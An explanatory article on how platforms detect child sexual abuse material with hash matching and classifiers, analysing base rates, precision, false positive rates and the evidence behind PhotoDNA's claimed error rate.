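# Detecting child sexual abuse material with imperfect classifiers when almost every image is innocent

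## What automated detection does, from upload to police report

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is any image or video that shows the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. Many companies that let people upload, store or send pictures run automated detectors to find it. In the United States, these companies report what they find through the CyberTipline to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes the reports to police in the US and abroad. Almost every picture the detectors examine is innocent. On a large service, perhaps a few in a million are CSAM, so even a detector that rarely errs can raise more false alarms than true ones, and somebody has to sort the true from the false.

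US federal law still uses the older term "child pornography", which many people in the field avoid because "pornography" implies consent. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) explains the legal definition, drawing on 66 interviews with platform staff, police, lawyers and others. The definition covers pictures of a real minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct, computer-generated pictures that a viewer could not tell from real ones, and pictures altered to show an identifiable minor in such conduct. Nudity alone does not determine whether a picture is illegal. Courts ask whether it is a "lascivious exhibition", weighing its focus, its setting and whether its maker meant it to arouse the viewer. A parent's snapshot of a baby in the bath is innocent, but a similar picture composed for a sexual audience may be a crime,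 and companies have to write their own rules for distinguishing the two.

### Known and new material

Known material is CSAM that somebody has already confirmed and fingerprinted. All other CSAM counts as new material, including a twenty-year-old picture that nobody has fingerprinted.

Much of the material in circulation has already been identified. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, pictures of one child have circulated for 20 years and appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC. NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before adding its fingerprint to the list they share with companies. At the end of 2025, the list held more than 12.1 million fingerprints, and 78 companies had chosen to use it.

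Jasper (2022), who then ran Google's trust and safety operations, wrote in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* that about 90% of the imagery the company reported matched material already identified. But that figure covers only what Google found, and known material is much easier to find. New material could make up more than 10% of all the CSAM on a service, and nobody can work out its share from the reports.

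New material matters for another reason: it may show a child whom someone is abusing now and whom no authority has yet identified.

### One image, step by step

When someone saves a photograph to an online storage account, the company's software computes a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that changes little if a person resizes or recompresses the picture. It then compares the fingerprint with a hash list, a database of fingerprints of confirmed abuse material. If the fingerprint is close enough to one on the list, the software raises a flag, an alarm on one item before any person has seen it.

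If the photograph matches nothing on the list, it may go to a classifier, a model trained on examples to score how likely an unseen image is to be CSAM. The software flags images that score above a chosen threshold. In NCMEC's *Minimum Child Safety Measures for Online Platforms*, a policy brief that recommends hashing and classifiers, the classifier is the only tool that can pick out newly made or little-circulated material. Not every company uses one. Five companies reported to the EU authorities on their scanning of messages and email for 2023 and 2024, and only Google and the social app Yubo mentioned classifiers for new material, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025). Companies can also find suspected material through behavioural signals and user reports, according to the Tech Coalition's *Understanding CSAM detection* (2026), an explainer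 from an industry group.

The next step depends on which detector flagged the file. Google has people review all newly identified CSAM before acting on it. Companies handle hash matches differently. Some report them automatically without anyone on staff opening the file, either because they have too few reviewers or because they want to spare reviewers from seeing it, as the Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* explains. Police in parts of the US need a warrant to open a file that no one at the company has viewed.

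Once the company has decided that the photograph is CSAM, it removes the photograph and decides what to do about the account. Google may send an educational warning, block access to certain products, or disable the account. The user can appeal, and Google will review the case up to twice. On the services that the European Commission's figures cover, 216 users in the EU appealed against a Google suspension in 2024, and 19 got their accounts back. Those numbers are small, but a wrong decision is serious because the user may lose email, documents and family photographs along with the account.

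Section 2258A of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, requires a company to report an apparent violation of the child sexual exploitation laws to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible after it gains actual knowledge of the facts. The section does not require companies to monitor users or search for child sexual abuse material, so scanning is voluntary.

The company also decides what to put in the report. It may include the uploader's email address and internet address, the time of the upload and the image itself, and it must keep the reported material for a year. At NCMEC, staff and software label the files, recognise duplicates and try to work out where the uploader is. NCMEC classes a report as a "referral" if it has enough information for police to act on, and as "informational" if it has too little or concerns a viral image that NCMEC has seen many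 times. In 2025, 77% of reports concerned uploads by users outside the US, 9% concerned users inside it, and the origin of the other 14% was unknown.

A report about an American user most often goes to one of 61 regional task forces on internet crimes against children. *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024) describes a detective there who starts the morning with eight new reports on top of the cases already open, and must decide whether to investigate each one, hand it to local police or close it. If the detective wants more account data, the company will ask for a warrant or other valid legal process.

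Some of these investigations find far more than the report contained. Google's *What is CSAM?* describes a case in which the company reported a single known file. Police found that the account holder had much more and was abusing children in person, and three children were rescued. Google chose the case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often reports end that way, but it does show why a match to an old picture can still be urgent.

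### How much passes through the system

In 2025 the CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports. Members of the public sent about 170,000 of them, and just over 300 companies sent the rest. Five companies accounted for more than three quarters of the total. Reports from companies contained 61.8 million files, including 29.4 million images and 26.3 million videos.

These figures count reports and files, not abused children or offenders. Fewer than half of the images and only 28% of the videos were unique, and hundreds of reports can concern the same person. More than 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon AI Services, which had found suspected CSAM in AI training data and supplied nothing that could lead police to an offender or a victim.

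The totals also rise and fall with the amount of scanning. Reports from companies dropped from 35.9 million in 2023 to 19.85 million in 2024. NCMEC attributes the drop partly to messaging services that gave up detection when they adopted end-to-end encryption, which prevents them from reading messages. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (Grimm, 2024) found that reports grew linearly over a decade and mostly followed the growth in social media accounts. Grimm takes this as evidence against claims of an "explosion" of abuse material.

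The totals are even less useful for judging a detector. They leave out the innocent images that the software flagged and a reviewer then cleared, as well as the CSAM that the software missed. Measuring errors requires knowing what happened to every image, including those that nobody flagged.

### Measuring a detector's errors

Take an invented batch of 1,000 images, 5 of which are CSAM, and a detector that sorts them like this:

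| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAM | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Innocent | 9 | 986 | 995 |
| Total | 13 | 987 | 1,000 |

Prevalence, also called the base rate, is the share of all screened items that are CSAM (here 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%). Recall is the share of CSAM items that the detector flags (4 out of 5, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of innocent items that it flags (9 out of 995, or about 0.9%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are CSAM (4 out of 13, or about 31%).

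The detector sorted 990 of the 1,000 images correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate, yet 9 of its 13 flags were wrong. This is possible because innocent images outnumber CSAM by 199 to 1, so accuracy depends almost entirely on how the detector handles innocent images. A program that never flagged anything would find no CSAM but would have a higher accuracy of 99.5%.

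False positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both depend on how many innocent images the detector flags. The false positive rate divides that number by the total number of innocent images, which is huge, so the rate looks small. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, so it describes the mix of images a reviewer sees.

Companies' published "error rates" need the same care. Google told the European Commission that its error rate in 2024 was 0.54%, meaning that reviewers had not confirmed 10 of the 1,834 items flagged by its hash matching. That is a precision of about 99.5%. The false positive rate can't be calculated because Google did not disclose how many items it had scanned. Meta reported 0.12% for the same year, but it divided the items it had restored after users appealed by all the items it had acted on, which leaves out every mistake that no user contested.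 Yubo reported 13%, but only for new material and the grooming of children. These figures are not comparable, though Google's does show that the 31% in the table does not apply to every detector, since matching against a carefully checked list can be right nearly every time.

The company can partly control these results by setting the threshold, the score or hash distance at which the software flags an item. Suppose a stricter threshold removes six of the nine wrong flags in the table but also loses one of the four right ones. Precision rises from 31% to 50%, and recall falls from 80% to 60%. The European Commission describes the same trade-off, saying that a setting that reduces one kind of error typically increases the other and that companies choose the balance to suit their service.

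CSAM makes up a far smaller share of images on real services than in the table. Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items in 2024 and identified just over 26,000 as CSAM, or about one in 370,000 (0.00027%). This counts only what Microsoft found, so the true prevalence may be somewhat higher, but it would have to be more than a thousand times higher to reach the table's 0.5%.

Reviewers' time is limited too. An employee of a child-safety organisation told Grossman and colleagues about a company that switched on PhotoDNA, a widely used perceptual hashing tool. In 90 minutes the tool flagged so much material, including many false positives, that the company's small team of moderators would have needed eight months to review it. This account is second-hand, but someone at another company described a similar experience.

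Prevalence, the detector's error rate and the number of images people can review therefore constrain each other, and the company has little control over prevalence. If CSAM is rarer, a larger share of the flags will be wrong unless the false positive rate also falls. A stricter threshold can lower that rate, but it will usually miss more CSAM. A looser threshold catches more, but only if there are enough people to review what it flags.

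## Estimating how many flags will be wrong

Before it switches a detector on, a company can estimate how many of the flags will be wrong. It needs the detector's recall (r), its false positive rate (f) and the prevalence (p) of CSAM among the images it will screen.

CSAM makes up a share p of the images and the detector flags a share r of it, so right flags amount to rp of everything screened. Innocent images make up the remaining 1 − p and the detector flags a share f of them, so wrong flags amount to f(1 − p). Dividing the right flags by all the flags gives the precision:

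precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. For the 1,000 images in the earlier table, it gives 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.009), or about 31%, the same result as counting the flags.

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), a mathematical paper on mass screening, uses the same rule in the form of odds:

odds that a flagged image is CSAM = (r / f) × odds before the flag

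The ratio r / f measures how strongly a flag counts as evidence. A detector with 80% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% multiplies the odds that an image is abuse material by 800, but if those odds started at one in several hundred thousand, they are still low afterwards. Mistaking a high ratio for a high probability of guilt is called the prosecutor's fallacy. As a rule of thumb, most flags are wrong if prevalence is far below the false positive rate.

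Stefan Axelsson described this problem in 2000 for software that looks for network intruders, where attacks are rare compared with ordinary events. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argued that computer security still had no clear understanding of what a low false alarm rate entails.

### How rare CSAM is on real services

To measure prevalence, a company has to publish both how much CSAM it found and how much it scanned. Of the five companies that reported to the European Commission for 2023 and 2024, only Microsoft and LinkedIn published both figures.

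| Company and year | Items scanned | CSAM found | Found per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 (worldwide) | over 11.7 billion | over 32,000 | 2.7 |
| Microsoft, 2024 (worldwide) | over 9.6 billion | over 26,000 | 2.7 |
| LinkedIn, 2023 (EU, images) | over 24 million | 2 | 0.08 |
| LinkedIn, 2024 (EU, images) | over 22 million | 1 | 0.05 |

LinkedIn's counts are so small that its rates are rough, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. At Microsoft's rate, LinkedIn would have found about 125 images over the two years instead of three. A figure from one service is therefore a poor guide to another. The EU has renewed the temporary rules behind these reports until 2028, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*, so more years of data should follow.

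All four rates are lower bounds on prevalence, closer to rp than to p, because they leave out whatever the detectors missed. Microsoft scanned these messaging and email services only for previously identified images and videos, using PhotoDNA and MD5, a fingerprint that matches exact copies. It could not have counted new material. If its tools caught half of the CSAM that passed through, the true prevalence was about 5.4 per million. Wrong identifications would lower that estimate, but Microsoft recorded reversals on only 22 items in 2024.

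Measuring prevalence directly is hardly practical, because at 3 per million, people would have to open about a million randomly chosen private images to find three.

When nearly all the flags are wrong, a company can't reliably estimate how many are CSAM by subtracting the number of wrong flags it expects from the total. Suppose a detector raises 10,024 flags on 10 million images and its maker puts the false positive rate at 0.1%. Subtracting the roughly 10,000 expected wrong flags leaves about 24 correct ones. If the real rate is 0.1003%, it leaves none. Nobody knows a false positive rate that exactly, so the company needs people to check the flags.

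### The example service

Suppose a service receives 10 million images a day and 3 in every million are CSAM, close to the rate Microsoft found. That makes 30 CSAM images a day and 9,999,970 innocent ones. The service runs a detector with 80% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

The detector flags 24 of the 30 CSAM images. It also flags 0.1% of the innocent images, or about 10,000. Precision is 24 / 10,024, or 0.24%, so reviewers would open more than 400 innocent images for every CSAM image.

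Better recall would barely improve precision. A detector that caught all 30 CSAM images would still raise 10,000 wrong flags, so its precision would be only 0.3%. The assumed prevalence of 3 per million may be too low, but even at ten times that rate, precision would be only 2.3%. For half the flags to be right, about one image in 800 would have to be CSAM, more than 400 times the assumed figure.

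That leaves the false positive rate. Rearranging the formula gives the rate that a service needs to reach a target precision P:

f = rp(1 − P) / (P(1 − p))

To reach 50% precision, the detector can raise at most as many wrong flags as right ones, which here means 24 wrong flags a day among 10 million images, or 2.4 per million. To reach 99% precision, it can raise at most one wrong flag for every 99 right ones, or about one every four days, which is 2.4 per 100 million images.

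| False positive rate | Wrong flags a day | Right flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 24 | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 24 | 0.24% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 24 | 2.3% |
| 10 per million | 100 | 24 | 19% |
| 2.4 per million | 24 | 24 | 50% |
| 2.4 per 100 million | 0.24 | 24 | 99% |

The table holds recall at 80% throughout, which is generous, since a stricter threshold usually costs some recall.

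Whether these targets are realistic depends on the type of detector. The European Commission repeats an estimate that PhotoDNA wrongly matches no more than 1 image in 50 billion. If that holds, the example service would average at most one wrong match about every 14 years. So wrong flags are mainly a problem for classifiers that look for new material.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer made a similar calculation about an EU proposal to scan private messages. The version in heise online's *Unprovoked mass surveillance* assumes that people in Germany send 2 billion messages a day, that one in a million is abusive, and that a detector classifies 99.9% of both abusive and innocent messages correctly. Each day, the detector would catch 1,998 of the 2,000 abusive messages and wrongly flag almost 2 million innocent ones. With 99.999% accuracy, there would still be ten wrong flags for every right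 one.

Those calculations are correct, but heise online is wrong to add that the "blatant disproportion" would remain even if one message in a thousand were abusive. At that prevalence, the 99.9% detector would raise about 2 million correct flags and 2 million wrong ones a day, so its precision would be 50%. That many wrong flags may well be intolerable, even though half of all flags would be correct.

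### Does 99% precision mean a 0.1% false positive rate?

The European Commission's report says that Thorn, a US nonprofit that makes detection software, can set its classifier to 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". On the example service, a 0.1% false positive rate gave a precision of 0.24%. A given detector with a 0.1% false positive rate has 99% precision at only one prevalence.

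For a classifier with 80% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate to reach 99% precision, about 11% of the images it scans would have to be CSAM. At 99% precision, the odds that a flagged image is CSAM are 99 to 1. A flag from this classifier multiplies the odds by 800 (0.8 / 0.001), so the odds before the flag must have been 99 / 800, or about 0.12, which is a prevalence of 11%. With the same false positive rate, the required prevalence would be 9% at perfect recall and about 17% at 50% recall.

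A test set might well look like that. If 1,100 of its 10,000 images are CSAM, the detector flags 880 of them and about 9 of the 8,900 innocent images, so its precision is 99%. Developers have good reason to use such a mixture, because they need plenty of CSAM to measure recall. But the proportion of CSAM in the test set is more than 35,000 times the proportion on the example service.

The European Commission's sentence is still incorrect if "false positive rate" loosely means the share of flags that are wrong, which the Commission may have intended. At 99% precision, that share is 1%.

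The report's source is a press release from Thorn (2021) about Safer, the product that contains its detection tools. Thorn claims 99% precision for known and unknown material together but gives no false positive rate or recall. It also says that Safer had hashed more than 6.7 billion files since 2019 and that its customers had identified more than 183,000 CSAM files, or about 27 per million. If Safer had wrongly flagged 0.1% of the innocent files, customers would have had about 6.7 million wrong flags and a precision below 3%. For 99% precision at those volumes, Safer could have raised only about 1,850 wrong flags, or one for every 3.6 million files.

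That still doesn't measure the classifier alone. Thorn doesn't say how many of the 6.7 billion files went through the classifier as well as the hash matching, and hash matches may account for most of the 183,000 finds. A tool that combines a very precise hash matcher with a much less precise classifier can have 99% precision overall.

Safe Online, which supported Thorn's work, gives better evidence in its article *AI CSAM Classifier*. It reports that the classifier screened more than 1.9 billion files and flagged more than 300,000 of them, about 0.016%, as potential CSAM. Nobody has published how many of those flags were right, but even if all of them were wrong, the false positive rate in that use was no higher than about 0.016%, roughly a sixth of the European Commission's 0.1%. At 0.016%, the example service would still get about 1,600 wrong flags a day, and its precision would be 1.5%.

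According to heise online, the European Commission also used the 99% figure in the impact assessment for its proposed law, and the companies never told the Commission what data they had tested on. Without knowing the share of CSAM in the test data, nobody can use a precision figure to estimate how precise a classifier will be on a real service.

### How the answer changes with what a company screens

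*Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) uses an example from finance to measure how poorly a detector's precision in one setting predicts its precision in another. The detector looked for sudden price moves in stock futures as a sign that officials had just made an economic announcement. Officials publish the dates of these announcements, so the researchers could check every detection.

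The detector was run on three sets of dates. On the Federal Reserve's meeting calendar, where every date had an announcement, none of the detections were wrong. On the first Friday of each month, where 82% of dates had one, 9% of detections were wrong. On the sixth to sixteenth business days of each month, where about 10% of dates had one, 82% of detections were wrong. Averaging the precision on the first two sets would have given an estimate of 95.5% for the third, but its actual precision was 18.3%. The prediction from Bayes' rule was 17.7%.

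The detector's false positive rate was 36%. The first test could not have revealed this because it included no innocent items that the detector could wrongly flag. Huang and colleagues conclude that testing a detector at high prevalence gives almost no evidence of how it will behave at low prevalence.

The share of CSAM varies even more between the places people search for it. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) examined NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers gathered from social media, image hosts and pornography sites to train nudity detectors. C3P found nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be CSAM or other abusive material of minors, about 1 in 1,000. This too is a minimum, because C3P did not search for material it had never seen before.

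Prevalence is higher still in reported material. In 2025 the UK's main hotline received 153,485 reports from outside sources such as the public, police and companies, and 15% led to action against criminal material, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Where Our Reports Come From*. Including correct reports of pages the hotline already knew about raises the share to 25%. Stopline, an Austrian hotline, lists 40,831 child abuse reports for January to July 2025, of which 32,293 (79%) involved illegal material. Nearly two thirds of those reports arrived in February, so one batch may have strongly affected the Austrian figure.

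The Internet Watch Foundation took action on 287,152 of the 287,273 reports that its own analysts created. Analysts create a report after they have found something, so this proportion doesn't measure prevalence.

The next table puts the example service's detector to work on each of these collections, treating every report as a single image:

| What the detector screens | Share that is CSAM | Precision |
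|---|---|---|
| All uploads to the example service | 3 per million | 0.24% |
| The NudeNet images | about 1 in 1,000 | 44% |
| Outside reports to the Internet Watch Foundation | 15% | 99.3% |
| Child abuse reports to Stopline | 79% | over 99.9% |

The lower rows are too optimistic because they are based on the detector wrongly flagging 0.1% of innocent images in every collection, and innocent images differ from one collection to the next. Most uploads to a general service are probably nothing like CSAM. But many of the reports that the Internet Watch Foundation rejects concern adult performers whom a website has styled and described as much younger, and a classifier is likely to get those images wrong. A company that moves a detector from all uploads to user reports should expect the false positive rate to rise along with prevalence, and measure it again. Recall can also change. In the finance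 study, it was 90% on one set of dates and about 66% on another.

Conditions for using a classifier are most favourable when police search a suspect's devices. *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (Wilde, 2026) reports on research classifiers at a German cybercrime unit that examine material seized under reasonable suspicion. The unit tuned them to miss as little as possible, and as a result they wrongly flag 5% to 7% of innocent items. Suppose a tenth of the images on a seized computer are CSAM and the classifier catches 95% of them. With a 6% false positive rate, 64% of its flags would be right, which would save an investigator a lot of work. On the example service, the same classifier would raise 600,000 wrong flags a day.

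Doctors use the same reasoning when they invite only people over 50 for bowel and breast cancer screening, as heise online points out. But a company that screens only reported images or suspicious accounts misses unreported CSAM held by people nobody suspects.

### Counting images, accounts or reports

The rates so far are per image. But a person might lose their account if any one of their images is wrongly flagged, and the chance of that grows with every upload.

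Suppose the example service has 5 million users who each upload two images a day, or 730 a year. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the chance that an innocent user gets through the year without a wrong flag is 0.999 to the power of 730, or 48%. The detector would therefore wrongly flag about half of all innocent users within a year.

A company can reduce these errors by acting only when an account collects several flags. Apple (2021) planned to do this for photos being uploaded to iCloud, but later abandoned the system. In testing, it compared 100 million innocent photographs with fingerprints of known CSAM and got 3 false matches. To be safe, it assumed a much higher rate of one in a million, and required about 30 matches before anyone at the company could see any of the matching images. It calculated that the chance of wrongly flagging an account would then be below one in a trillion.

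Requiring several matches before flagging an account is very effective if the errors are independent. With 10,000 photos and an error rate of one in a million, about 1% of innocent accounts would have at least one false match, and practically none would have 30. But one person's photos resemble each other. If one photo happens to match a fingerprint on the list, near-identical shots taken in the same minute may match it too, so the real risk is higher than it would be with independent errors. A 30-match threshold also misses anyone who stores fewer than 30 known images.

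The choice of unit can also change a published error rate. In 2024 Google confirmed 1,824 CSAM items from users in the EU and reported 503 accounts. Its reviewers rejected another 10 flagged items, giving an error rate of 0.54% per item. If those 10 items came from 10 otherwise innocent people, 10 of 513 flagged accounts were innocent, or 1.9%. If they all came from one such person, 1 of 504 was innocent, or 0.2%. Google's figures don't show which case is closer to the truth.

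Snap's *European Union Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse (CSEA) Media Scanning Report* (2026) has a similar problem. It lists 189,057 flagged items and 61,774 enforcements for 2025. The ratio of enforcements to flagged items, 33%, isn't the precision, because Snap left out flagged items that it removed under its other rules.

A flag can also correctly identify abuse material but implicate an innocent person. In 2024, prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open around 2,300 investigations because the people referred to them had done nothing wrong. According to Wilde, someone had hijacked their social media accounts and used them to post abuse material. A test that measures accuracy per image would count those detections as correct.

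A single report can cover many files, and it can fail for reasons unrelated to the detector. Levy and Robinson (2022) write in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* that the UK's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from NCMEC in 2021 and referred 20,038 of them to local police. Some of the other reports turned out not to concern child abuse, but some were merely incomplete, and a report can contain too little information to act on even when the image in it is plainly illegal. The 19% referral rate is therefore not a measure of precision.

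## Matching known images by perceptual hash

Matching uploads against a list of confirmed images should raise far fewer wrong flags than a classifier does, because the software only has to recognise a picture that a person has already judged. The number of wrong flags depends on how similar two pictures must be to count as the same.

### Exact copies and near copies

A cryptographic hash such as MD5 or SHA-256 turns the contents of a file into a number of fixed length. Identical files always give the same number. Changing the shade of a single pixel gives a different one (Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó, *Do You See What I See?*, 2021). *SoK* (Scheffler and Mayer, 2023), a survey of content moderation on encrypted services, puts the chance that two different files share a number at about 1 in 10³⁸. If the example service compared its 10 million daily images with a list of 10 million hashes, it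 would make 100 trillion comparisons a day and still expect no accidental match within the age of the universe.

Copies of an image online are rarely identical. People resize pictures and save them in other formats, and each change alters the cryptographic hash. Microsoft's *Tackling Proliferation of Child Abuse Material with PhotoDNA* (2013) reports that matches were extremely rare with exact hashes, even between pictures that looked the same.

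A perceptual hash tests whether two pictures are "alike enough", in the words of Shenkman and colleagues, so two different pictures can sometimes match. Microsoft (2009) announced PhotoDNA, the best-known perceptual hash, after developing it with Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College. Farid (2019) told a US House committee in his testimony, *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, that PhotoDNA produced more than 95% of the nearly 18 million CyberTipline reports made in 2018.

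### How PhotoDNA and PDQ compare pictures

Microsoft has never published PhotoDNA's full algorithm. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, pieced together the likely steps from what its creators have disclosed:

1. The software converts the picture to greyscale and shrinks it to 26 × 26 pixels.
2. It divides this small picture into 36 overlapping squares, each 6 pixels wide.
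3. In each square it measures how sharply the brightness rises and falls, horizontally and vertically. This gives four numbers per square, each between 0 and 255.
4. It strings the results together into a list of 144 numbers, which is the hash.

The software usually compares two hashes by calculating the Euclidean distance between them. It squares the difference between each pair of numbers, adds up the squares and takes the square root. If all 144 numbers differed by 12, the distance would be 144. A threshold of 150 therefore allows a typical difference of about 12.5 in each number, on a scale that runs to 255.

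PhotoDNA has no official threshold. Steinebach suggests one between 150 and 175, based partly on a test with 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses. At 150, PhotoDNA recognised almost 99% of the copies he had recompressed or resized, and no two different photographs came within 200 of each other. He also compared 600 photographs with a varied collection of 160,000. The closest pair, at a distance of 50, were colour and black-and-white versions of the same photograph. The next closest, at 221, appeared to be two shots from one series.

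That second test made about 96 million comparisons, roughly a millionth as many as the example service would make in a day. Steinebach warns that a service checking billions of images against a longer list may need a stricter threshold.

PDQ is a free alternative that Facebook released with *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019). It also starts by reducing the picture to a small grid of brightness values, here 64 × 64. The discrete cosine transform then describes the grid as a mixture of broad and fine wave patterns. PDQ takes the strengths of 256 of the broader patterns and writes a 1 for each strength above the median and a 0 for each of the others. The distance between two of the resulting 256-bit strings is the number of positions at which they differ, known as the Hamming distance.

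A toy version with 16 bits shows the comparison:

| Image | Hash | Bits that differ from the listed image |
|---|---|---|
| Listed image | 1011 0010 1100 0101 | 0 |
| Resaved copy | 1011 0010 1010 0101 | 2 |
| Unrelated image | 0110 1011 1000 1100 | 8 |

With a threshold of 3, the software flags the copy and ignores the unrelated image. But 16 bits are far too few for real use. If each bit of an unrelated image's hash were set by a coin toss, about 1 unrelated image in 94 would be within 3 bits of any given entry on the list. Under the same assumption, with 256 bits and a threshold of 31, wrong matches would occur less than once in 10³⁷ comparisons.

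The hashes of real photographs follow the coin-toss model most of the time. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2022) compared a million photographs from Flickr with 50 others each. The PDQ hashes of unrelated photographs differed on average in 128 of their 256 bits, with a standard deviation of about 8, which is almost exactly what coin tossing predicts. The hashes of heavily recompressed copies differed from those of their originals in only two or three bits on average, and those of enlarged copies in about six.

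Yet the closest pair in those 50 million comparisons differed in only 10 bits, which would essentially never happen if the bits were random. The two images were most likely shots of the same scene. In another 12.5 million comparisons between recompressed photographs, the closest pair differed in 64 bits. So wrong matches come mostly from pictures that resemble each other, and the number of wrong matches depends on how many such pictures a service holds.

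### Where "1 in 50 billion" comes from

The estimate that PhotoDNA wrongly matches no more than 1 image in 50 billion is poorly documented. The European Commission wrote in 2023 that the estimate was "based on testing". In a 2026 USENIX Security paper, *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel trace it to Farid's 2019 testimony, in which he gave an "expected error rate of approximately 1 in 50 billion" but described no test.

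The figure of one error in 50 billion images is older than PhotoDNA, and seems to have begun as a target and later become a description of performance. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel quote requirements from 2008, which they attribute to Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid. Any detection technology had to analyse an image in under two milliseconds, recognise at least 99% of abuse images, and misclassify no more than one image in 50 billion. In SafeToNet Foundation's *Digital Crime Scenes* (2021), Farid agreed with an interviewer that such terms were "set up to fail", and said that any one of them would have been impossible to meet even with current technology. He thought the companies had been trying to solve the wrong problem, and that PhotoDNA took on the narrower one of recognising known pictures.

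ICMEC, the International Centre for Missing and Exploited Children, gives another estimate of 1 in 10 billion. Steinebach mentions a claim of less than 1 in 1 trillion from an NCMEC study, and suspects that the study mixed measurement with mathematical assumptions. These two estimates differ by a factor of more than 100, so they can't both describe the same test.

A false-positive rate this low is very hard to test directly. In 2011 Farid said that PhotoDNA had scanned more than 2 billion images without a false positive. When a detector makes no errors in n trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Scanning 2 billion images without a false positive therefore shows only that the rate was below about 1 in 670 million. Showing that it was below 1 in 50 billion would take 150 billion images without an error, or almost 16 years of scanning at Microsoft's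 2024 volume.

### Per comparison or per image?

The figure could refer to each comparison between two hashes or to each image that a company checks against its whole list. For the example service, with 10 million images a day and an assumed list of 10 million hashes, the difference is enormous:

- If 1 comparison in 50 billion is wrong, the 100 trillion daily comparisons produce 2,000 wrong matches a day.
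- If 1 image in 50 billion is wrong, the service gets one wrong match in about 14 years.

The wording favours the second reading, because the 2008 requirement is about misclassifying "an image", and an image is misclassified if it wrongly matches anything on the list.

Microsoft's totals are also evidence against the per-comparison reading. Under that reading, a list of 10 million hashes would wrongly match 1 in 5,000 images. Microsoft scanned 9.6 billion items in 2024, so it would have had about 1.9 million wrong matches, or more than 70 for each item it identified as CSAM. But it told the European Commission that it had too little data to calculate an error rate, and the Commission's report for 2023 and 2024 mentions reversed decisions on only 34 items. Microsoft's list may be shorter than 10 million, and reviewers may have discarded some wrong matches before anyone counted them, but neither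 seems likely to explain such a large difference.

This evidence supports the per-image reading but doesn't confirm the number. At a rate of 1 in 50 billion, Microsoft should have expected less than one wrong match among the 21.3 billion items it scanned over the two years. The 34 reversals may have had causes other than wrong matches, such as a mistake on the list. A per-image rate also goes out of date as the list grows, because doubling the list roughly doubles the chance that an innocent image will match something on it.

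### An independent test on faces

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran leaked PhotoDNA code on 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces and compared every photograph with every other, about 20.5 billion pairs in all. They then looked at the close pairs to check whether the pictures were different. They found one wrong match at a threshold of 150 and 32 wrong matches at 175, where the rate was about one in 640 million comparisons. They say the results hold for the version of PhotoDNA Microsoft now uses.

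They estimate that with 10 million hashes, 0.05% of face images would wrongly match at the stricter threshold and 1.6% at the looser one. If every image on the example service and on its list were a celebrity portrait, the service would wrongly flag about 5,000 images a day at the stricter threshold and about 160,000 at the looser one.

Portraits are a hard case for PhotoDNA. It shrinks images to 26 × 26 grey pixels, and at that size two people facing the camera against a plain background can look much the same. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found no wrong matches when they tested photographs without people. Their celebrity collection is narrow, consisting mostly of frontal views, and a single wrong match at 150 is not enough to estimate the rate reliably. The true rate could be several times higher or much lower.

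Still, phones hold many portraits, and CSAM often shows faces. Suppose a tenth of the uploads and a tenth of the list entries resembled the celebrity photographs, and no other pairs ever collided. Only 1% of the comparisons would then be between two portraits, but the stricter threshold would still give about 49 wrong flags a day, more than the service's 30 CSAM images. Companies seem to do much better in practice, since Google's reviewers confirmed more than 99% of its hash matches in 2024. Google may use other hashes or stricter thresholds, and ordinary portraits may vary more than those of celebrities.

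Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel take Meta's reported error rate of 0.12% as support for their estimates, but Meta's figure is a share of the items it acted on, while theirs is a share of all images. If 0.05% of innocent images on the example service matched wrongly, over 99% of its flags would be wrong, far more than the 0.12% Meta reports.

The test also found that PhotoDNA missed 24% of similar pairs at a threshold of 150, whereas Steinebach found it missed about 1% of copies. Much of the gap probably comes from what each study counted as a copy. Steinebach compared files with resaved versions of themselves. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also counted separate photographs of a person in nearly the same pose, and a company looking for known images might not expect those to match.

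### Rates for other perceptual hashes

Scheffler and Mayer collected published false positive rates for perceptual hashes, ranging from 1 in 1,000 images to 3 in 100 million. The lowest rate comes from Apple's test of NeuralHash, which it designed for a scanning system it later abandoned. They calculate that even at that rate, a service handling 4.5 billion innocent images a day would wrongly match about 135 of them.

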